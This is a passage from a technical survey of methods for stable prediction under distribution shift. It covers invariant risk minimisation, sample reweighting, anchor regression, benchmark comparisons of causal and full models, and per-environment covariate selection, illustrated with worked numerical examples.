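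Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs less computation. It adds a penalty to the pooled regression for each variable's weight, in proportion to how much including that variable could change predictions between environments. It examines only subsets up to a limited size to keep the computation manageable, but still finds the causes under further assumptions about the structure of the data. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) replaces the enumeration of subsets with an approximate probability for each. Both methods run faster but give somewhat less certain results.

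### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP and EILLS choose among recorded variables, which is of little use when the predictors are pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 for learning the features as well. The model consists of a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a predictor $w$ that uses them. Write $w\circ\Phi$ for the model that applies $w$ to these features, and $R^e$ for the error in environment $e$. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total error over the training environments, but it admits only pairs that meet this constraint:

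$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)\;\le\;R^e(v\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every environment } e \text{ and every alternative predictor } v$$

The constraint requires the same predictor to be optimal in every environment. A representation that includes an unstable feature should violate it, since the best use of that feature differs between environments. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that searching for truly invariant representations is hard in practice and in some cases intractable in theory.

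Most applications therefore use an approximation, IRMv1. As *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes, it fixes the predictor $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty on the gradient of the error:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e \Bigl[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

The gradient measures how much the error in an environment would change if someone scaled all the predictions up or down slightly. For squared error, it is zero when the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions. EILLS is stricter because it requires the residuals to be uncorrelated with each selected variable.

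Two related objectives, risk extrapolation (REx) and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), do not require an invariant predictor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines REx as penalising differences in error between environments, and group DRO as minimising the error in the worst observed group. The table gives the best linear predictor under each objective when the training environments have $s = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. REx has the strongest possible penalty here, so its errors in the two environments must be equal.

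| Objective | Weight on $N$ | Error at $s=1$ | Error at $s=0.5$ | Error at $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 3.35 |
| Group DRO | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.84 |
| REx | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3.64 |
| IRM, or EILLS with a large $\gamma$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Group DRO gives the lowest worst-case error in training, but it offers little protection against a reversal that no training environment contains. REx finds a predictor that uses $N$ and happens to have equal errors in both environments. A third value of $s$ would prevent this, because the error of a predictor that uses $N$ is quadratic in $s$ and can take the same value at no more than two points.

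IRM succeeds here because there is only one unstable variable. Suppose the data include a second one, $M = tY + h'$, with $h'$ independent noise of variance 1. In one training environment $s = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, and in the other $s = 0.5$ and $t = 1$. The associations of $N$ and $M$ with the outcome differ between the environments, but the sum $N + M$ equals $1.5\,Y$ plus noise in both. A representation with $C_0$, $C_1$ and $N + M$ therefore satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, and its error of 0.47 is lower than the 1.0 from using the causes alone. If both associations later reverse, so that $s = t = -1$, the error rises to 6.2.

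ICP and EILLS reject $N$ and $M$ in this example because they treat each variable separately. With the other three variables in the model, the weight on $N$ falls from 0.44 to 0.22 between the environments. A method that can form any combination of variables generally needs more environments than there are unstable variables, because each additional environment rules out only one more direction. IRM's linear theory requires at least as many environments as predictors, which Fan and colleagues call impractical.

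When a large network fits every training case exactly, its residuals are zero, so its IRMv1 penalty is also zero, whichever features it uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features. The paper proposes extrapolating the penalty as if the training environments were more diverse, and reports better results in simulations and with overparameterised models.

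*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study in which IRM did little better than ordinary training on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM's performance also depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. IRM also fails when the stable features determine the label completely. Many classifiers can then be perfect in training, including some that also use spurious features, and all of them satisfy IRM's constraint. Ahuja and colleagues responded in 2021 with an information bottleneck, which favours representations that retain less information about the input.

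### One environment: reweighting the sample

An analyst with data from a single source cannot observe which associations change across sources. Sample reweighting is meant to remove the correlations among the predictors, so that a model is less likely to use one variable as a stand-in for another. Kuang and colleagues introduced global balancing for this purpose in 2018, adapting a technique from research on treatment effects that weights cases so that treated and untreated groups have the same average characteristics.

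Global balancing treats each predictor in turn as the treatment. For yes-or-no predictors, it chooses case weights $W_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{\sum_{i:X_{ij}=1}W_i\,X_{i,-j}}{\sum_{i:X_{ij}=1}W_i}-\frac{\sum_{i:X_{ij}=0}W_i\,X_{i,-j}}{\sum_{i:X_{ij}=0}W_i}\right\|_2^2$$

where $X_{i,-j}$ stands for all the predictors of case $i$ except the $j$th. The analyst then fits a weighted regression. In the version that Kuang and colleagues recommend for many predictors, a neural network first compresses the data, and the balancing applies to the compressed features.

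The loss is zero when the weighted predictors are independent. If every combination of values occurs in the data, weights inversely proportional to the frequency of each combination make the predictors independent. Kuang and colleagues prove that their algorithm can then predict stably, given the invariance assumption.

A simple example shows how reweighting helps. Two independent yes-or-no causes, $A$ and $B$, are each present half of the time, and the outcome is 1 only when both are present. A non-causal variable $N$ is 1 in 80 per cent of cases where the outcome is 1 and in 20 per cent of the others. $N$ adds no information once $A$ and $B$ are known, but a linear regression still gives it a coefficient of 0.21. This is because a linear model cannot represent how the causes combine, and $N$ is correlated with the resulting error. Reweighting the data so that all eight combinations of $A$,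 $B$ and $N$ are equally common reduces the coefficient on $N$ to zero.

The improvement has a cost in precision. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i W_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

In this example, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 640. With ten such non-causal variables, each related to the causes in the same way but otherwise independent, it would fall to about 12.

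Weighting can reduce the effective sample size even more when predictors are continuous. For two normally distributed predictors with a correlation of 0.3, weights that make them independent without changing either one's distribution leave 88 per cent of the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.45 they leave 55 per cent, and at 0.5 or above the variance of the weights is infinite. Practical methods therefore accept some remaining dependence or aim only for zero correlation.

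Sparse variable independence, a method published in 2023, addresses this problem. It alternates between reweighting the cases and selecting variables, so the weights do not have to remove correlations among the causes. Leaving these correlations in place preserves more of the sample and does no harm if the model has the right form. The selection step also helps exclude unstable variables that imperfect weights have left correlated with the causes.

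No choice of weights helps if a spurious variable carries information about the outcome beyond what the causes provide, because weights that depend only on the predictors do not change the distribution of the outcome given all the predictors. In the running example, the best predictor is still $\tfrac{1}{2}(C_0 + C_1 + N)$ under any such weights. The invented sepsis registry, which leaves out patients without sepsis from the other wards, has the same problem. If an analyst reweights its records so that ward and immune status are independent and each is evenly split, the sepsis rate is then 15 per cent on the research ward and still 100 per cent elsewhere. The seed test handles both examples correctly, so reweighting is a poor substitute for it when selection depends on the outcome.

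Random sample weighting, also from 2023, creates artificial environments by drawing many random sets of weights that depend on the predictors and treating each weighted dataset as an environment. It then applies a method that looks for invariance. This can work under covariate shift, but it would fail in the running example. Weights that depend on $N$ also change the distribution of $e$, so $\{C_0, C_1\}$ is not invariant across the artificial environments, while $\{C_0, C_1, N\}$ is. The method would therefore favour the set that includes $N$.

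### A known spurious variable instead of a known cause

Sometimes an analyst knows a variable that a model should not use, such as the hospital where a scan was taken. With tabular data, the analyst can delete the column, but other columns may contain the same information, and in an image there may be no column to delete. Another approach is to penalise the model during training if its predictions or internal features depend on the variable.

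A common penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions by comparing the averages of many functions. For scans from two hospitals, the penalty is small if the model's features have similar distributions in both. An analyst can compare the hospitals' scans overall or only among patients with the same outcome, and the right choice depends on why the spurious variable is associated with the outcome. D-separation gives these answers for a cause $C$ and a spurious variable $N$:

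| Why $N$ is associated with the outcome | $C$ and $N$ overall | $C$ and $N$ given the outcome | Suitable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ is an effect of the outcome | Dependent | Independent | Given the outcome |
| Selection depends on $N$ and the outcome | Dependent | Independent | Given the outcome |
| $N$ and the outcome share a hidden cause | Independent | Dependent | Overall |

The wrong penalty can make a model inaccurate without making it stable. In the running example, $N$ is an effect of the outcome, so a conditional penalty removes it from a linear predictor and keeps both causes. If the predictions must instead be uncorrelated with $N$ overall, the best linear predictor is $\tfrac{1}{2}(C_0+C_1)-\tfrac{1}{4}N$. Its training error is 2.75, only slightly below the 3.0 from always predicting the mean, and it still uses $N$, so its error still depends on $s$. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*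 likewise bases the choice of MMD penalty on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

Group DRO is an alternative when the outcome and the spurious variable each have only a few values. The analyst forms a group for every combination, such as landbirds in front of water, and minimises the error in the group where it is highest. This requires enough cases in every group, including the groups that go against the spurious correlation. It would be impossible in the sepsis registry, since one of the four groups is empty.

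A known spurious variable can also replace the seed in the seed test, with the test's conclusions reversed. In the registry that leaves out some night arrivals, the ward was a harmful seed, but used this way it would correctly identify time of arrival as spurious. However, this method finds only spurious variables connected to the known one. If the known variable is a pure effect of the outcome, the test would miss other pure effects and group them with the causes.

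### When the environments are mixed together

Large datasets often combine many sources without recording which case came from where. Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that the environments needed for ICP or IRM cannot, in general, be recovered from such data without additional information or assumptions.

A small example, which is not from their paper, shows why. Suppose that a yes-or-no outcome is equally common in two hospitals of equal size, and that two yes-or-no predictors, $A$ and $B$, are independent of each other given the outcome. The percentages below show how often each predictor has the same value as the outcome:

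| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First possibility:** $A$ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **First possibility:** $B$ | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| **Second possibility:** $A$ | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| **Second possibility:** $B$ | 75% | 75% | 75% |

$A$ is stable and $B$ is unstable under the first possibility, and the reverse is true under the second. The combined data have the same distribution under both, because $A$ and $B$ are each right 75 per cent of the time and are independent given the outcome. No algorithm given only the combined data can determine which predictor is stable, however much data it has. Methods for inferring environments from such data must therefore rely on a further assumption, stated or not.

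Knowing each patient's hospital would settle the question, and so would knowing a related variable, such as the date of admission if one hospital contributed mostly older records. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this kind of auxiliary information. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* describes how ZIN learns a function that maps the auxiliary variable to each case's share in several environments, while also learning the invariant features. The auxiliary variable must not carry information about the outcome once the stable features are known, or the learned environments would make stable features look unstable. The date of admission, for example, would be unsuitable if treatment had improved over time.

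The impossibility result implies that an analyst needs some source of information to separate causal from spurious variables, but that source need not be a seed. Fan and colleagues prove a similar limit for a single environment. For any linear predictor that uses a non-causal variable, there is an environment consistent with their assumptions in which that predictor gives exactly the expected outcome. Regression on data from that environment would not reveal the problem.

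Strong assumptions about the form of the relationships can also substitute for a known seed. Gu and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a single environment is sometimes enough if, for instance, the outcome equals a function of its causes plus independent noise and no equally simple description works in the opposite direction. Such assumptions require knowledge about the whole system instead of a particular variable, which may be harder to obtain.

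The table matches the main methods to what an analyst has available. All the methods also need enough data to detect the differences they rely on.

| Data or knowledge available | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One environment and a known cause | Seed test | The outcome blocks every path from the seed to the non-causal variables, and faithfulness holds |
| Several environments, few predictors | ICP | The outcome's mechanism is the same in all of them |
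| Several environments, more predictors | EILLS, FAIR or the relaxed estimator of Gu and colleagues | Every unstable variable changes its association with the outcome among the training environments |
| Several environments, images or text | IRM | There are more environments than unstable features |
| Several environments similar to those expected later | Group DRO | New environments resemble mixtures of the observed ones |
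| One environment with every cause recorded | Global balancing, sparse variable independence or random sample weighting | Non-causal variables add no information about the outcome once the causes are known, including in the training data |
| A known spurious variable | Dependence penalty or group DRO | The penalty matches the reason for the spurious correlation, or every group has enough cases |
| Mixed environments and an auxiliary variable | ZIN | The auxiliary variable reveals differences between environments but adds nothing about the outcome given the stable features |
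| Mixed environments and nothing else | None that works in general | – |

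## When dropping non-causal variables helps and when it costs accuracy

All of these methods require deciding whether to leave some predictors out of the model. Dropping the non-causal ones protects best against the worst possible shift, but it can make predictions worse, especially if the shift is mild or the data lack some of the outcome's causes. In a comparison on 16 real tasks, models restricted to causes were never more accurate in new environments than models that used every predictor.

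### The worst-case guarantee

The theoretical case for dropping non-causal variables is a result about the least favourable environment. Suppose that the data include every cause, and that the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of distributions that can arise without a change in the outcome's mechanism. The causal predictor $f_{\text{causal}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C = c]$ then satisfies

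$$f_{\text{causal}} \in \arg\min_{f}\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(Y-f(C,N))^2\bigr]$$

where $f$ can be any function of the causal variables $C$ and the non-causal variables $N$. In other words, no predictor has a lower error in its own worst environment. Zuo and Wang credit the result to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018) and, for sufficiently rich classes of shifts, also to Christiansen and colleagues (2022).

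A short argument shows why it holds. The causal predictor misses only by the noise, so its error is the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every environment. For any other predictor $f$, consider an environment in which the non-causal variables carry no information about the noise, for example because someone sets them at random. The error of $f$ there is

$$\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_{\text{causal}}(C)-f(C,N))^2\bigr]$$

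which cannot be below $\sigma^2$. In the running example, $Y = C_0 + C_1 + e$ and $N = sY + h$, this environment has $s = 0$. The model with all three variables has an error of 1.75 there, of which 1.0 comes from the noise and 0.75 from the difference between the two predictors.

The argument fails if no such environment can occur. If $s$ always stays between the break-even points of 0.45 and 2.22, the larger model does better everywhere. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the worst environment, so a predictor with a slightly higher worst-case error may do much better in nearly all the environments where people use it.

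### Anchor regression

Between using every predictor and using only the causes there are intermediate choices. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, lets the analyst set the balance between accuracy and robustness. It needs an anchor $A$, a variable from outside the system that drives differences between environments. The hospital where a patient was treated could be one. With $R_\beta = Y - \beta^\top X$ as the residual and a categorical anchor, the method chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

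$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R_\beta-\mathbb{E}[R_\beta\mid A])^2\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[R_\beta\mid A])^2\bigr]$$

The first term measures the spread of the residuals within hospitals. The second measures how far the average residual in each hospital is from zero. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, and a larger $\gamma$ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another. In linear models, the solution minimises the worst-case error over shifts that are in the same directions as those among the training hospitals and up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

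A variation on the running example shows the trade-off. Suppose $N = Y + h + a$, where $a$ is 1 in one training hospital and −1 in the other, perhaps because the hospitals record doses differently. Anchor regression then gives $N$ a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$. The table shows the resulting errors in new hospitals with different values of $a$.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on $N$ | $a=0$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ | $a=5$ |
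|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited (causes only) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For any finite limit on the shift, keeping some weight on $N$ gives a lower worst-case error than dropping it. The error is a third lower if $a$ stays between −1 and 1, but only 4 per cent lower if $a$ can reach 5. Dropping $N$ therefore sacrifices much more accuracy when an analyst expects small shifts than when they expect large ones.

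Choosing $\gamma$ requires a judgement about unseen environments. Anchor regression also protects only against the kind of shift the anchor produces. If the association between $N$ and the outcome reversed, so that $s = -1$ with $a = 0$, the model fitted with $\gamma = 4$ would have an error of 1.61.

### A comparison on 16 real tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared causal and full models on 16 tabular classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, sepsis, income, unemployment, voting and whether a student will answer a question correctly. Each dataset covers several environments, which Nastl and Hardt call domains. In the diabetes data, for example, race defines the domains.

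Nastl and Hardt sorted the predictors using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They labelled a predictor causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set adds predictors that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, the causal set consists of sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set adds predictors such as obesity and diet, and the full set also includes conditions that diabetes makes more likely, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

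| Task | All predictors | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set, they trained a range of models, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and tuned every method over 50 trials. They chose the settings by accuracy on validation data drawn only from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

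In all 16 tasks, the full models had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set did better than the narrower causal set. In seven tasks, the full models also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain. The causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

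Even effects of the outcome improved accuracy in new domains when added to the causal predictors, in all five tasks that had them. On their own, they did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains. In the running example, by contrast, adding $s$ lowers accuracy when $s$ reverses.

Methods designed to find stable relationships did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM, REx and related methods, and none of these methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal set. The PC algorithm returned causes of the outcome in only four of 14 tasks, and ICP did so in one of six. For unemployment, PC selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

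Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the predictors for each task. Subsets beat the full set only in the task about students' answers. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that a short list of known causes will predict well elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how well a complete set of causes would predict. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority outcome, which suggests that their predictors held too little information. Five measurements out of 7,491 cannot be all the recorded influences on whether a patient dies. The study also did not include the seed test, which might have kept many more variables. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, but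 show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind.

They argue that if each domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the best possible classifier in one domain is also the best in every other, which could explain why full models succeed. This is true if the weights depend only on the predictors, but it can fail when records are selected by outcome. Suppose the invented sepsis registry kept 1 per cent of the patients without sepsis from the other wards instead of none. About 92 per cent of its patients from those wards would then have sepsis, compared with 10 per cent in the hospital, and the best classifier for the registry would be wrong about most patients on those wards.

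### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which the full models had the largest advantage, using the original study's plots of how much each predictor's relation to the outcome changes between domains. That relation changed the most for several predictors labelled causal, including birthplace and race in the income data, and barely changed for many non-causal ones. Dropping the non-causal predictors therefore removed stable information and kept some of the unstable relationships.

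If the invariance assumption holds, a causal mechanism should not change in this way. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unrecorded variables confound the relationships. The effects could also really differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \varepsilon$, with $x$ as the causal feature and $r$ as the others. After training with $s = 1$, the full model did better when tested with $s = 1$, and the model with $x$ alone did better with $s = -1$. If the features are independent with variance 1, the full model's error is $1 + (1-s)^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ and the smaller model's is $1 + s^2\lVert b\rVert^2$, so the full model is more accurate until $s$ falls to half its training value.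 But $r$ helps determine $y$ in this equation, so changing the sign of $s$ reverses part of the outcome's mechanism instead of a spurious correlation. The simulation illustrates how large a shift must be before dropping $r$ improves accuracy, but it does not test causal prediction.

Similar results had appeared earlier for images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each covering several environments. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on every dataset.

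In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular domain generalization benchmarks lack shifts that make spurious correlations misleading. On these benchmarks, a model that exploits such correlations keeps its advantage in the test environments, and accuracy in training and test environments rises together.

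ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their labels, does contain a harmful shift. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which this correlation is strongly positive in two environments and strongly negative in a third. Standard algorithms did well in the first two but poorly in the third. Adding another environment with a positive correlation left the gap large, but adding one with a negative correlation brought the worst accuracy much closer to the rest.

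The dispute is about which shifts are typical, and the design of a benchmark cannot settle that. A benchmark that reverses a correlation will favour causal models, as the seed method's simulations did. Nastl and Hardt's study uses domains based on real differences between groups of people, so its results are a better guide to what happens when a model moves between such groups. They may be of little use for a hospital that changes how it records data. Nastl and Hardt mention that causal methods may have an advantage when a clinical information system changes or when predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals. Average accuracy can also hide failures in part of the new data, as Salaudeen and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

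The methods may be part of the problem. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few training environments are not enough to check the conditions that would guarantee success. Most methods still push the model towards those conditions, for example by making its features look alike across environments. This can remove information about the stable features, which the model needs in any environment. Vuong and colleagues note that combining several models, or averaging the weights of one model at different points in training, has beaten ERM by a wide margin, and suggest that this works because it preserves more of that information.

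### Non-causal variables as stand-ins for missing causes

A non-causal variable can improve predictions in new environments when one of the causes is unrecorded, because it may carry information about changes in that cause. In an example from Zuo and Wang, the outcome is $Y = C_1 + C_2 + e$, where $C_1$ is unrecorded, and a non-causal variable $X = C_1 - C_2 + h$ responds to both causes. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. $X$ does not affect $Y$, but it can serve as a proxy for $C_1$.

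The best prediction from $C_2$ alone is $C_2$, which misses by $C_1 + e$ and has an error of 2.0. Adding $X$ makes it possible to estimate the missing cause. The sum $X + C_2$ equals $C_1 + h$, and half of that sum is the best guess at $C_1$, so the prediction becomes

$$\hat Y = C_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(X + C_2) = \tfrac{3}{2}C_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}X$$

with an error of 1.5. $X$ has no correlation with the outcome on its own, because its links through the two causes cancel, so a ranking by correlation would have put it last. The seed test with $C_2$ as the seed would keep $X$, since their partial correlation given the outcome is −0.71.

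Whether $X$ helps elsewhere depends on what changes. The table shows the errors if the weights stay as they were in training:

| Change in the new environment | $C_2$ alone | $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in $C_2$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 2 in $X$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Extra noise of variance 6 in $X$ | 2.0 | 3.0 |

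When the missing cause $C_1$ shifts, the model that includes the non-causal variable $X$ is more stable, because $X$ rises along with $C_1$ and corrects part of the error. When $X$ itself becomes noisier, its benefit shrinks and disappears at an added variance of 2. The harm comes from keeping the weights fixed. A model refitted in the new environment at that variance would halve the weight on $X$ and have an error of 1.75, so $X$ would still be worth including.

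Proxies may explain some of Nastl and Hardt's results, since their causal sets were small and surely left out many causes. Zuo and Wang give laboratory measurements as a medical example of proxies. They reflect a patient's underlying condition, which nobody observes directly, but that relationship can weaken when a hospital changes how it takes or reports the measurements.

The seed test keeps many such proxies but removes pure effects of the outcome, such as some symptoms of a disease. Machlanski and colleagues point out that restricting a model to causes discards important information when predicting an illness from its symptoms. If the illness produces the same symptoms everywhere, dropping them reduces accuracy with no benefit.

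### Choosing the predictors separately for each environment

Since no single set of predictors is best under every shift, Zuo and Wang propose choosing a set for each environment. A noisier proxy has a larger variance and a weaker correlation with the recorded causes, and an analyst can see both without knowing any outcomes. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), needs several training environments and works as follows:

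1. Fit one model for each candidate set of predictors, using the pooled training data.
2. In each training environment, summarise the predictors, for instance by their standard deviations and correlations, and measure the error of every model.
3. Learn a rule that maps the summary to the model with the lowest error. The rule can be as simple as a small decision tree.
4. In a new environment, compute the same summary from records without outcomes, and use the model that the rule selects.

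The method can average the models instead of selecting one. A version for many predictors gives each predictor a weight between zero and one.

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on the proxy example in 60 test environments, where they shifted the mean of $C_1$ or added noise to $C_2$ or the proxy $X$. Its average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping $X$ and 3.38 for always dropping it. In this mix of shifts, most of the benefit came from keeping $X$. When no training environment had disturbed $X$, EACS did no better than always keeping it, and it did worse when the training data were noisy and scarce.

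In one real application, the task was to predict hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, with each of 730 days as an environment. The mean squared errors on held-out days were:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Model whose weights all vary with the summary | 30.37 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Ordinary least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| ICP | 47.44 |

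EACS reduced the error of least squares by about 4 per cent. For anchor regression, the selected $\gamma$ was 1 every time, which makes it the same as least squares. Requiring invariance reduced accuracy the most, because ICP found no set of predictors that was invariant across days and so predicted the average. Letting every weight vary with the day's weather gave the best result. The proxy simulation suggests that this flexibility reduces accuracy when there are many irrelevant predictors or when the new shifts are larger than those in training.

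The gains were much smaller in census data on the incomes of about 1.66 million people, with US states as environments. EACS had an error of 0.6140, compared with 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6165 for least squares. Its 0.4 per cent improvement over least squares is small next to the variation between groups of held-out states. The flexible model's error was 0.6134 with a learned summary but 1.1792 with a simpler fixed summary, mainly because it failed in Alaska, whose population differs greatly from those of the training states. EACS had an error of 0.6152 with the same fixed summary.

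Some shifts cannot be distinguished using the predictors alone. For example, adding noise of variance 6 to $C_1$ has the same effect on the distribution of $C_2$ and $X$ as adding it to $X$. Dropping $X$ raises the error from 3.0 to 8.0 if the noise is in $C_1$, but lowers it from 3.0 to 2.0 if the noise is in $X$. No rule that uses only unlabelled records can make the right choice in both cases, so the analyst has to know which shift is more likely or collect some outcome data.

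### What a few labelled cases can settle

Sometimes a new hospital can supply outcomes for a small number of its own patients, and these can be used to choose between models directly. This is a form of domain adaptation, not stable prediction in the strict sense. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out how many cases the choice requires in linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*

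Their example is a model for skin cancer that moves to a population with different skin tones. The analyst knows that the relation between skin cancer and one symptom will change, but is unsure about a second symptom. The candidates are a model with only the causes and a model that adds the second symptom, both trained on plentiful data from the original population. With $K$ candidates and $n$ labelled cases from the new population, the difference in error $\Delta$ between the best candidate and the others must satisfy roughly

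$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log K}{n}$$

If the difference is large enough, a suitable procedure can match the best candidate, provided that the original data are plentiful and the distribution of the predictors has not changed too much. If the difference is smaller, no algorithm can reliably match the best candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited data from the original population. The formula leaves out constants, so it shows how the requirement grows but not the exact number of cases needed.

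In the running example, it implies that the number of cases needed to detect which model is better varies widely. At $s = -1$, the model with only the causes beats the larger one by 3.5. At $s = 0.5$, the larger model is ahead by only 0.06, and detecting this difference takes about 56 times as many cases. Increasing the number of candidates from two to 1,000 has a much smaller effect, multiplying the number of cases needed by about ten.

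Ordinary cross-validation on the labelled cases may be far less efficient. Kostin and colleagues note that the difference it needs can be proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, in which case a difference 56 times smaller would take about 3,100 times as many cases. Their procedure avoids this by combining candidates and narrowing the list in stages.

Learning a model with $d$ predictors from the new population alone takes a number of examples proportional to $d/\epsilon$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible error. With a good candidate and large enough differences between candidates, a number proportional to $d$ is enough, which is far fewer when $\epsilon$ is small. Kostin and colleagues also show that large shifts produce large differences between candidates in linear causal models, so causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift. When the differences are too small to detect, choosing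 the wrong candidate does little harm.

### Using stable features to correct unstable ones

An analyst can learn how an unstable variable relates to the outcome in a new environment without observing any outcomes there. In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues proposed using predictions from the stable variables as provisional labels to adjust how the model uses the unstable variables in each new environment.

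Suppose that a yes-or-no outcome is equally balanced, and that predictions from the stable features are right 75 per cent of the time everywhere. An unstable feature was right 90 per cent of the time in training. In a new hospital, the two agree in only 35 per cent of the records. If they make their errors independently given the outcome, the accuracy $q$ of the unstable feature there satisfies

$$0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1-q) = 0.35$$

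which gives $q = 0.2$. The feature is now wrong 80 per cent of the time, so reversing it gives predictions that are right 80 per cent of the time. That is better than the 75 per cent from the stable features, and much better than the 20 per cent from a model that still trusts the unstable feature.

The same idea works in the running example, although this calculation does not appear in any of these papers. Because $N = s(C_0 + C_1) + se + h$, we can estimate $s$ in the new environment by regressing $N$ on the two causes, which requires no outcome data. The best predictor for that value of $s$ has an error of $1/(1+s^2)$. At $s = -1$ this is 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the model with only the causes and 4.5 for the uncorrected larger model. The error never exceeds 1.0, so with enough records the corrected model is at least as good as dropping $N$.

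This correction requires the unstable variable to be independent of the causes given the outcome. The seed test rejects variables that appear to meet this condition with respect to the seed, so they are natural candidates for correction. An unstable variable that shares a hidden cause with the outcome does not meet the condition. It may be unrelated to the recorded causes in every environment, and unlabelled records would then not reveal that its association with the outcome had reversed.

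### Rules for deciding

What the analyst can learn about the new environment should determine the approach:

- With some labelled cases from the new environment, compare a short list of candidate models on them. If the errors are too close to separate, either choice is acceptable there.
- With only unlabelled records, check whether the doubtful variable's spread and its correlations with the known causes have changed. If they have, correct its weight when the outcome is the only link between the variable and the causes, and otherwise drop it unless a missing cause could explain the change.
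- With no data from the new environment, judge each variable by why it is associated with the outcome. Habits of recording, prescribing or selecting cases can easily differ between hospitals, so variables that depend on them are the first to drop. A symptom that follows from the biology of a disease is usually safe to keep.
- Before dropping anything, compare the model that uses only the causes with a constant prediction. If it is hardly better, it will be stable but useless, and the analyst needs to record more causes or accept some proxies.

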